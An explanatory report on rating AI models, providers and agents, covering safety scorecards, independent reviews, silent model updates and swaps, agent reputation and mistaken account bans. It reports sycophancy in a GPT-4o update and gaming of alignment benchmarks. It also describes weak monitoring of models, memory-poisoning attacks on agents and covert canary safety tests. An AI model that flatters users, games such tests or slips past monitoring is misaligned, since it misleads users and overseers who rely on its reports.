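Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but outsiders must then trust whoever holds the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats public-vote sites and the private tests of companies such as Scale AI as two forms of private evaluation, because both hide some of the process. A firm that writes secret tests and also sells training data to the developers it ranks has a conflict of interest.

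Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on benchmarks for alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developer intends. It is hard to tell whether training improved the model's conduct or only its benchmark scores. If the model only learned to do well on the test, it will not behave as well in work nobody is testing.

### Two scorecards for companies

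The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one of the best-known scorecards, grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven volunteer experts give letter grades on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and companies' answers to an optional survey. The table shows the overall grades from December 2025 and July 2026, and the July grades in two areas. The existential safety grade covers a company's preparations for keeping much more powerful AI under control.

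| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | D- | F |

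Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4. If the scores are plain averages of the seven experts' grades, one expert raising Alibaba's grade by a full letter would add 0.14 to its score and put it ahead of Z.ai.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford and other universities, measures only what companies disclose about their leading models. The latest edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies submitted their own reports and that the index team wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

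*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive, because the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would still have been only about 45. To separate real change from stricter marking, the team would also have to score the same companies under the old rules.

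The Transparency Index is designed to reward only disclosure, so a company that admits to a bad practice can score higher than one that follows a good practice without disclosing it. This is defensible because outsiders can't judge conduct they don't know about, but IBM's score of 95 doesn't measure how safe its models are. The experts behind the AI Safety Index try to judge conduct, but they also depend on what companies disclose. The three leading companies in that index each earned their best grade for information sharing.

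A single broken promise seems to have little effect on a company's overall grade. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Over the same period, OpenAI's grade fell, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same, and Meta's rose. Because the grade covers 37 indicators, improvements elsewhere can offset a withdrawn pledge. A designer who thinks some commitments matter more than others should report them separately.

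### What reviewers learned from unpublished evidence

Some evaluators can read material that companies don't publish. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the internal version of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against its intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They did not attribute this to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

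The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. From these, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A grade based on the published report would therefore have been too generous. The AI Safety Index's grades could have the same problem, because they are based on published material and what companies choose to add in the Index's survey.

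This was a fairly light review, based on that one document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a deeper study that followed in November, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing.

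In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of Anthropic's public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

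A scorecard would probably reduce METR's October judgement to a pass and leave out the most useful part, the reasons behind it. Trust based on limited capabilities stops being valid as models improve, whereas good monitoring could protect against the next model too. METR's readers know about these weaknesses only because Anthropic let outsiders look. A company that shows reviewers nothing avoids such findings, so a fair scorecard has to count missing evidence against the company.

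### One trust score or several

A single rank is useful when a model that is better at one task is usually better at others. Fleisig and colleagues found that win rates varied widely between languages and types of task. Suppose model X beats model Y on 70% of coding prompts but on only 40% of writing prompts. If 30% of voters ask about code and the rest ask about writing, X wins 49% of all votes and ranks below Y. If 40% ask about code, X wins 52% and ranks above Y. The models are the same in both cases, and a programmer could not learn from either result that X is clearly the better choice for code.

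Separate scores for each task solve this, but each score is based on fewer votes. A model with 10,000 votes has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. If those votes are spread evenly over 20 categories, each category score has a margin of about 30 points, and a vote-rigger needs far fewer votes to change it. A site can handle categories with few votes as the Beta score handles newcomers, by starting each category at the model's overall score and adjusting it as votes arrive. Until enough people have voted in a category, its score will be a poor measure of how well the model does that task.

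Averaging across areas hides even more for companies. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, and a business choosing a supplier may care about neither area. Scoring each company by its weakest area, as Prost proposes for reputation systems generally, would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. This would stop companies from offsetting poor preparation with good publicity, but Meta and Mistral would no longer have different grades.

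A profile of a model and its provider is usually more useful to readers than a total score. A hospital could ask for the model's test results on medical questions, the provider's record on privacy and the date of the last outside review, and ignore how charming the model is in conversation. Companies compete for a high total partly because a single number is convenient for headlines.

### Whether providers fear a bad score

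Providers clearly care about their models' ranks, as Meta's testing of 27 variants shows. It is less clear whether they fear a poor grade for conduct. The Future of Life Institute hopes its index will create reputational pressure, and companies pay it some attention. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the index's previous edition, that five leading companies had answered its survey for the first time.

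Answering a survey takes little effort, however, while keeping a pledge to pause can make a company lose its lead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. The companies that retreated were the four with the highest grades, so high grades did not stop them. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers score in the middle of the Transparency Index for a similar reason, because they want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

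Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to care about the company's record. In October 2026 the campaigner Nathan Calvin published a list of criticisms, including the weakened pledge and a letter about security incidents that Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's long reply, which admits some mistakes and lists safety decisions that cost the company money, such as strict filters on biology questions and support for a state safety law. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations compelled several of them.

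Amodei's reply shows that criticism from informed people stings, but not that a bad grade drives customers away. A study like Cabral and Hortaçsu's of eBay sellers would check whether a provider's contracts or subscriptions fell more after a bad scorecard than those of similar companies whose grades had not changed. With nine graded companies and two editions a year, it would take a long time to tell a real loss of business from chance.

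## Carrying a score over when a model is updated

A rating helps the next customer only if they will be dealing with the same thing that was rated. Buyers on eBay could usually assume this because sellers changed slowly. But a provider can replace a model overnight and keep its name, and an agent's owner can do the same with the model inside the agent. The operator of a reputation system therefore has to decide what a score describes and how much of it to carry over after a change.

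### What a score describes

A score could describe a brand, a version name, a set of weights or a deployment. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training. A deployment is the weights plus the written instructions, tools and settings a company runs them with.

A brand is the least specific name to attach a score to, since ChatGPT has run on a long series of models. A version name is narrower, but it can also cover several models. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o through five major updates in ChatGPT during the model's first year, each with further training.

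Two companies can run the same model weights and get different answers. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic had traced the problem to three bugs in its infrastructure, including the software that routes requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September (*Model output quality*, 2025).

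Customers deal with a deployment, which can change without new training. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions for Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, went live because of rogue employees or bad updates.

A score with a narrower label describes more accurately what the customer will get, but it rests on fewer reports. A brand's score may rest on millions of reports, most of them about models that no longer run, while a score for one exact deployment may rest on a dozen.

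Chauvin and colleagues credit Chen, Zaharia and Zou with finding, in 2022, significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services they tested. The same three researchers then compared versions of ChatGPT on a range of benchmarks. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites that comparison as evidence that a service can change without notice to its users.

### Three versions of GPT-4o in five days

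The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had changed the reward signals, the grades that steer a model during training. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

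Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

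Within five days, the name GPT-4o had therefore referred to the sycophantic model, the same model with corrective instructions, and the earlier version. Anyone who filed ratings under that name would have mixed all three. The ratings might not have revealed the problem, because users in the trial liked the sycophantic model. Customer ratings are good for catching errors such as a wrongly booked flight, but they can reward a model that agrees with its users too readily.

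OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to list their known limitations. Such notices help a scorekeeper separate one version's ratings from the next, but they can't cover changes that the provider hasn't noticed, such as Anthropic's routing bugs.

### Paying for one model and getting another

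Resellers can go further and deliver a different company's model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three services.

To identify each model, the researchers sent it a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with a database of known models. Of the 24 models on sale, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two of the services advertised GPT-5, but their answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. In a test on known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, a rate that would produce fewer than one false match in 24. However, four of the 11 matched a newer or larger model in the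 same family as the one advertised, which doesn't look like cost-cutting.

The researchers also found that a test of a model's identity is not a reliable test of its quality, or the reverse. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the identity test matched all three to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers could not establish why their results were so poor. In another case, a service that advertised GPT-4o-mini seemed to be running the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen scored within two points of GPT-4o-mini on hard science questions, so a check of science alone would have missed the apparent swap, but it fell 11 points behind in competition mathematics.

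*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through one account. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise each model from its answers to 55 questions. When they bought GPT-5 directly from OpenAI, the classifier recognised 97% of the answers. The figure was 89% to 97% at five of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, and 13% to 71% at the other four. A low figure suggests that a gateway supplied a different model but doesn't prove it, because instructions added by the gateway could also lower the figure. The researchers hid the gateways' names, so customers can't use the results to choose between them.

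Some replacements are public. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 mostly inexpensive services for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a changelog entry from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters, about twice as many. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept rating the service under the old model's name.

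### How a test on sampled answers detects a swap

A customer can't identify a model from one answer, because the same model gives different answers to the same question. Gao and colleagues therefore compare a set of answers from a trusted copy of the model with a set from the service under test.

Suppose that the prompt asks for a colour in one word, and that the trusted copy answers "red" five times while the service answers "tan" five times. Define the similarity of two answers as the share of positions at which they have the same letter. Two copies of "red" have a similarity of 1, and "red" and "tan" have a similarity of 0. The test adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets:

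1 + 1 − 2 × 0 = 2.

If both sets came from the same model, answers would be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result would be close to zero.

To check whether a result could be luck, the tester shuffles the ten answers into two new groups of five and repeats the calculation many times. There are 252 ways to divide them, and only two separate every "red" from every "tan". If the models were identical, the chance of a difference this large would be 2/252, or 0.8%. With only two answers from each source, the chance would be one in three, which is too high to rule out luck.

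Real answers are longer and more varied, so Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten answers to each. In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77% against compressed or otherwise altered models. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 services that hosted Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. Some of the flagged services differed from Meta's original as much as a different model would have. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test.

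The test can also flag honest companies, because a host may reasonably choose how random the answers are, discourage repetition or add default instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these choices. It runs a trusted copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and records how often each produces answers that the model would normally be very unlikely to give. It then adjusts for the randomness of the answers from the service being tested, counts the unlikely ones that remain, and flags the service if there are more than the legitimate settings would explain.

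The false alarm rate was at most 7% at each of 26 apparently honest services, but it depends on the list of settings that count as legitimate. When that list left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time.

The table shows how often the test caught a host that advertised the open model Qwen3.8-27B but answered some requests with another model. Each test used 200 requests at the host's default settings.

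| Model used instead | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The test is weakest at telling a model from its previous release. This is a problem for scoring updates, because a host could advertise the new version but still serve the old one for some requests, and the new version's ratings would then partly reflect the old one.

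Chauvin and colleagues have a less expensive way to detect that a model has changed. They look for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first words, so that even at the least random setting it sometimes begins with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the words stops appearing. Checking five such prompts three times an hour would cost about 52 cents a year for an average service in their study. The method can alert a scorekeeper that the old ratings may be out of date, but it can't show what changed or whether the model got better.

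The method in *API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, which the developers of closed models don't publish. For those models, a tester can only compare a reseller with the official service, or the official service with its own earlier answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a dishonest provider might recognise test questions and answer them with the genuine model. They also point out that a host may swap models to cope with heavy demand, so a positive test result doesn't prove intent to cheat.

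### The argument that agents cannot hold a reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that better tests and labels won't solve the problem, because agents built on language models lack what reputation needs. They list eight preconditions:

- The rated party keeps one identity over time.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- The same parties deal with each other repeatedly.
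- Both the rated party and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe its conduct or get reliable reports of it.
- It suffers when its reputation falls.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others learn from seeing it punished.

People roughly meet these conditions, in their view, because a person has one body, which lasts, feels pain and can't be copied.

Four properties of agents make it hard to attach a lasting score to them. First, an agent is an assembly of a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its owner can replace any of them without changing its name. Second, a new prompt can change the character that the model plays. Third, the agent's memory is a file outside the model, so an operator can erase it and an attacker can add to it. In one attack, researchers planted false memories in agents with a success rate of 98%. Finally, anyone can copy an agent or start a new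 one in seconds.

As a result, customers can't be sure which agent they are dealing with, and its record doesn't predict what it will do. Punishment doesn't reform the agent either, since it loses the lesson when its operator clears its memory. An owner can earn a high score with a good model and then switch to a worse one, a form of build-and-exploit attack. A cheat can copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and benefit from the resemblance. Hu and colleagues conclude that scores can do harm, because users trust a highly rated agent with riskier tasks while its operator escapes scrutiny. They compare such an agent's record to the credit score of a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose separate personalities may not remember one another's actions. In response to the objection that this trivialises the illness, they say they are comparing only the problem of assigning responsibility.

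They also consider the objection that models are becoming more stable. They reply that better training may steady an agent's character, but its owner can still change its parts, clear its memory or copy it. Agents that learn continually might remember a punishment, but they would also change all the time. They answer the objection that people change too by arguing that nobody can copy a person or restore them to an earlier state.

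Hu and colleagues' case is strongest on identity and predictability, where the studies of swapped models support it. It is weaker on the need for a party that can suffer. A washing machine can't suffer, but reviews still help buyers avoid a bad one and reduce its manufacturer's sales. They reply that manufacturers are liable for defects and that their products stay the same. But an agent's owner can also accept liability and freeze the agent's configuration, and a marketplace could require both. Hu and colleagues also cite Cheng and Friedman's theorem as proof that no score for agents can be sybilproof, but the theorem covers only symmetric rules.

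Hu and colleagues propose constraining agents in advance instead of scoring them afterwards. A cryptographic record would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, and any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. Software would compare the agent's actions with a declared specification and restrict or stop the agent when it deviated from it.

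Unlike scores, such rules work from an agent's first day and hold whichever model it runs on. For example, a travel agent might be allowed to spend at most $500, and only on airline websites. But the agent can obey both rules and still book badly timed flights for everyone, which customers would learn only from each other's reports. The reset rule is also too strict for an agent that remembers its customers, which would never build up a record because its memory changes with every conversation. Hu and colleagues list how finely to define a configuration as an open problem.

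### Scoring the owner instead

Hu and colleagues accept that the owner or provider of today's API services can be held responsible even if the agent doesn't persist, because these operators can bear the consequences. They expect this to fail as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of a long chain gets blamed for actions they have little understanding of or control over. It fails completely when an agent has no owner, and they point to blockchain agents that already control their own money.

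The reply works well for large providers. OpenAI still existed after it withdrew the sycophantic update, and it published an account of its mistakes and changed its release process. A company protecting its reputation would behave this way, although we can't tell how much reputation influenced OpenAI. Hu and colleagues themselves explain that a company's reputation works because its shareholders, managers and employees can lose money or jobs.

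It works less well for small resellers. Zhang and colleagues found that the operators of 15 of the 17 shadow services didn't disclose a verifiable identity. Four of the services had closed before the researchers finished writing, and their owners could return under new names, which would be whitewashing again. A marketplace can refuse agents that nobody answers for or require a deposit from them, but customers who buy elsewhere don't have that protection.

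An owner's score can also hide a bad agent. If an owner has 50 equally busy agents, and 49 serve customers well 98% of the time but one does so only 60% of the time, the owner's average is still about 97%. The marketplace can avoid this by using the owner's record only as a starting point for each new agent, then giving more weight to reports about that agent.

Blame is harder to assign when a supplier causes the fault. Suppose a small firm runs a customer service agent on a model that the developer updates without notice, and the agent starts promising refunds the firm doesn't offer. Customers will rate the firm, which is fair if it could have chosen a fixed version of the model and didn't. But the silent update should also count against the developer. A provider's record could include how often it changes models without notice and how quickly it reverses bad changes.

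### App ratings and the sale of names

App stores deal with a simpler form of this problem. Apple lets developers reset an app's summary rating when they release a new version, although the written reviews remain. Google Play bases an app's rating mainly on recent ratings.

Apple's rule allows for the possibility that an update has fixed the faults people complained about. But developers choose when to reset, and those with poor ratings have the most reason to do it. The main deterrent is that an app with hardly any ratings may look unattractive. Google's rule doesn't give developers this choice, but it gives old ratings less weight even if the app hasn't changed, and a bad update lowers the rating only as new ratings arrive.

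A name can also change owners while the product stays the same. Tadelis, in earlier work on business names, modelled a market in which firms sell their names and customers don't notice the change of owner. He found that good names have a price, but that the market can't ensure that only good firms buy them. An incompetent firm may gain as much as a competent one from customers who expect good service. The market also gives an owner who is about to retire, and has no future customers to lose, a reason to treat the last ones well if that raises the price of the name.

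An agent's ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings stay with the token. Hu and colleagues note that the owner can also replace the agent's software and keep the ratings. A buyer can therefore get an established record without earning it, as with a resold user account.

A public blockchain at least shows the transfer, whereas customers may never hear that a restaurant has been sold. A marketplace can treat the transfer like an update and keep only part of the old record. If it kept none of it, a departing owner would lose the reason to behave well. Some owners would hide the sale from the marketplace by handing over their wallet's secret key instead of transferring the token.

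### How much of the old record to keep

Suppose that an agent's old version has 980 good reports and 20 bad ones, and that its new version serves customers well only 80% of the time. After 50 reports, the new version has 40 good and 10 bad. If the site keeps a fraction k of the old record, the Beta score becomes

(980k + 40 + 1)/(1,000k + 50 + 2).

The table compares three choices of k. The last column shows how many customers the agent would serve before its score fell below 0.95, the minimum a marketplace might require for large orders.

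| Old record kept | Score on the day of the update | Score after 50 reports | Customers served before the score falls below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98 | 0.97 | About 194 |
| A tenth | 0.97 | 0.91 | About 14 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.79 | Starts below 0.95 |

If the site keeps the agent's whole past record after an update, about 39 customers get bad service before the score falls below the threshold. If it keeps a tenth of the record, about three do. The agent's score on the day of the update is nearly the same in both cases, so an honest owner loses very little from the stricter rule.

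Carrying over none of the old score would protect customers best in this example, but it would penalise good updates. A new version as good as the old one would need about 30 reports to get back to 0.95. An agent that gets 30 reports a month and updates monthly would spend almost all its time below the threshold, so its owner might put off a security fix to protect the score.

A tenth isn't the right fraction for every record, however. If the old version had 100,000 reports, a tenth would be 10,000, and 50 new ones would hardly move the score. It makes more sense to ask how many reports the old record is worth as evidence about the new version. If p is the old score and d is the typical difference in quality between one version and the next (measured as a standard deviation), the answer for a long record is roughly

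p(1 − p)/d² − 1.

This matches the uncertainty of the inherited score to the differences the site has observed between versions in past updates. With p = 0.98 and a typical difference of two percentage points, the old record counts as about 48 reports, however long it is. If versions typically differ by five points, it counts as about seven. In the example above, the score after 50 new reports would be 0.88 with a two-point difference and 0.81 with a five-point difference.

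A site can estimate d by comparing the scores of earlier versions, and it can use different values for different kinds of change. An agent should keep almost all of its record when a typo in its instructions is corrected, but lose most of it when its model is replaced with one from another developer.

Owners will look for ways around the rule. One who wants to switch to a cheaper model could do it in 20 small steps, each keeping nearly all the old record. The site can prevent this by measuring each change against the last version it properly tested. An owner with a poor record might also release a trivial update to get a fresh start, so the site has to discard good and bad reports in the same proportion and decide for itself when an update counts. Serious incidents, such as selling customers' data, should stay on the owner's record whatever happens to the agent.

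### Provisional scores after an update

A site can also mark a score as provisional until it has more information about the new version. *SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) proposes this for agents. It is one person's draft, written at SwarmSync.AI and due to expire in September 2026. The proposed system gives each agent up to 1,000 points for completing tasks, honouring payments, handling complex work, behaving safely and proving its identity. The safety part, worth 100 points, comes from canary tests, which covertly try to make the agent do something harmful.

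Stone assumes that safety scores stay stable when a developer updates the model behind an agent. As a precaution, the score becomes provisional for 30 days after the system detects a major update. If the scores of more than 20% of agents shift by over 15 points, Stone treats the assumption as false and requires a review of the design. The draft also counts all of an operator's agents together when determining when to start testing, so that nobody can avoid the tests by spreading work over many agent names.

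The 30-day period doesn't fit the rest of the design well. The safety score covers the last 90 days, and the draft doesn't remove tests of the old model. Take an agent that scored 95 on safety before an update and would score 65 on its new model alone. If the tests are equally weighted and evenly spaced, its score after 30 days is

(60 × 95 + 30 × 65)/90 = 85.

The provisional label disappears at this point, although two thirds of the evidence is still about the old model. The agent's safety score also stays above 80, the minimum for the draft's highest tier, until day 45. In the draft's sample record, an agent takes 18 tests in 90 days. At that rate it would take only six during the provisional period, fewer than the ten the draft requires for a safety score.

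It would be better to end the provisional period once there is enough evidence about the new version. Suppose a marketplace gives every updated agent 20 new test tasks and removes the provisional label if the agent fails at most one. An agent that succeeds on 98% of tasks would pass 94% of the time, and one that succeeds on 80% would pass 7% of the time. The tasks must look like real orders. The test could take an afternoon, so an honest owner wouldn't have to wait a month.

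The label also needs consequences, which Stone's draft doesn't specify. A marketplace could lower the agent's spending limit or hold its payments a little longer until it passes. Otherwise the label only warns customers who read it, and a customer's own agent may look only at the score.

Providers can make an update safer by running both versions for a while. Customers who depend on the old behaviour can keep using the old version while others try the new one, and each version collects its own reports. Running two models costs the provider more, and someone has to decide when to switch off the old one. But if the new version is worse, the provider can return to the old one, which is still running and has kept its score.

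## Acting on a score: errors, reasons and appeals

A provider that releases a bad model can bring back the old one within a day, but a user whose account it closes by mistake loses their saved work, and perhaps a tool they need for their job, until the company admits the mistake. Providers therefore need to act on low scores in a way that allows for some scores being wrong. When a decision harms someone, the main protections are notice, reasons, a chance to reply and an independent review, together known as due process.

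### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people trying to misuse the model. Its detector catches 95% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 95 abusers and about 1,000 innocent users, so roughly 11 in 12 flagged accounts belong to innocent people.

This happens because abusers are such a small share of all users, a share known as the base rate. Innocent users outnumber abusers by 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces more false flags than there are abusers. If 10,000 of the million users were abusers, the same detector would flag 9,500 of them and 990 innocent people, and most flags would be correct. The worst kinds of misuse are also the rarest, so flags are least reliable for the misuse that providers are most inclined to act on.

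A second check can help. If it confirms 95% of the flagged abusers but only 1% of the flagged innocent users, 90 abusers and 10 innocent people remain. But the second check must rely on different evidence from the first. A filter that reads prompts is likely to flag a security researcher who discusses malware all day, and a second filter of the same kind may repeat the mistake.

### Matching the response to the evidence

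A provider can respond to a flag in several ways, and the mildest responses cost innocent users very little.

| Response to a flag | What an innocent user loses | What an abuser can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing, apart from some worry | Everything |
| Refusing the suspicious request | One answer | Reword the request |
| Pausing risky capabilities until a review | A few days of specialist work | Ordinary use |
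| Suspending the account until a review | A few days of all work | Nothing on this account |
| Closing the account, with a review only on appeal | Weeks of work, or everything if the appeal fails | Nothing on this account |

In the example, the provider affects about 10.5 innocent users for every abuser it stops. A response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 10.5 times as much harm per abuser as it costs each innocent user. If a two-day pause costs an innocent user $50, it has to prevent more than about $530 of harm per abuser. If a permanent closure costs them $2,000 in lost work, it has to prevent more than $21,000. Few spammers do that much damage, but someone seeking help with a weapon could do far more.

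A serious suspicion justifies suspending an account immediately, but not closing it permanently. Suspension stops an attack just as well, and staff can then read the record. At ten minutes each, the 1,095 flagged accounts would take one reviewer about a month. If the reviewer judges 95% of them correctly, the provider will close the accounts of 90 abusers and 50 innocent users. Closing every flagged account would affect 95 abusers and 1,000 innocent users.

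Anthropic already uses some milder measures, according to its help pages. It warns users whose prompts seem to break its policy, and it links warnings for API customers to the level of violations across the whole account. Individual subscribers banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data, although the type of violation may limit what they get. This reduces one of the worst harms of a mistaken ban, the loss of the user's work.

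### What ban and appeal figures can show

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses. The table gives its figures for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and adds three rates.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
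| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Reversals per 100 bans | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Neither of the last two rows is Anthropic's error rate. Reversals per appeal cover only the 3.5% of banned users who appealed, and those users are not typical. An innocent customer has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who runs a thousand fake accounts can just open another, so wrong bans are probably more common among appealed bans than among all bans. But reviewers may also uphold some wrong bans, which the rate counts as correct.

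Measuring errors by reversals per ban counts everyone who didn't appeal as correctly banned. Some of these people may have missed the notice, switched to a competitor or assumed that nobody would read their appeal.

Very different error rates could produce the same 42,000 reversals. If Anthropic wrongly banned 420,000 accounts, one in five of their owners appealed, and reviewers accepted half of those appeals, there would be 42,000 reversals and 3.7% of bans would have been wrong. If Anthropic wrongly banned only 46,700 accounts, nine in ten owners appealed, and all of those appeals succeeded, there would also be 42,000 reversals, but only 0.4% of bans would have been wrong.

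The change between the two periods is just as hard to interpret. Appeals succeeded three times as often in 2026, either because Anthropic made more mistakes or because its reviewers became better at recognising them. Anthropic also doesn't publish separate figures for different kinds of ban, so the totals combine bans for repeated policy violations with bans for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve.

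To measure its errors, a provider could draw a random sample of bans and ask staff who had no part in them to judge each case again. If they found 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the error rate would probably be between 2% and 4%. For the first half of 2026, that would be about 230,000 to 460,000 wrongly banned accounts. The chance that an innocent user gets banned also depends on how many innocent users there are. In the example above, that chance is 0.1%, although 91% of the flags are wrong.

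### Mistaken suspensions in 2026

On 5 June 2026 an issue at OpenAI "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", according to the company's status page, which did not give the number of accounts or the cause. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a monitoring site's copy of the notices, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and announced a full recovery at 16:09, but was still finding affected users at 21:19. OpenAI closed the incident the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began, and reported that it had restored all the wrongly suspended accounts and emailed their users.

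Some users disputed this on OpenAI's forum, though outsiders can't check their claims. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a student posting as Kanon0917 reported being banned at 17:53 UTC that day, after the first announcement of recovery, and said their appeals had gone unanswered for several days. OpenAI's staff moved the case to a private support ticket.

Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained of losing an immediate appeal while OpenAI restored the accounts of people who had waited. Staff replied that OpenAI had banned this account a day before the mass suspension (which they dated to 5 July, apparently meaning 5 June) and that specialists had reviewed the case by hand, so the ban may have been correct. But staff confirmed that support can't reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. Under that rule, the users who appealed fastest could be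 the only ones a company doesn't help if it discovers a fault after rejecting their appeals. A provider that finds a faulty detector should recheck every decision the detector influenced, including closed appeals.

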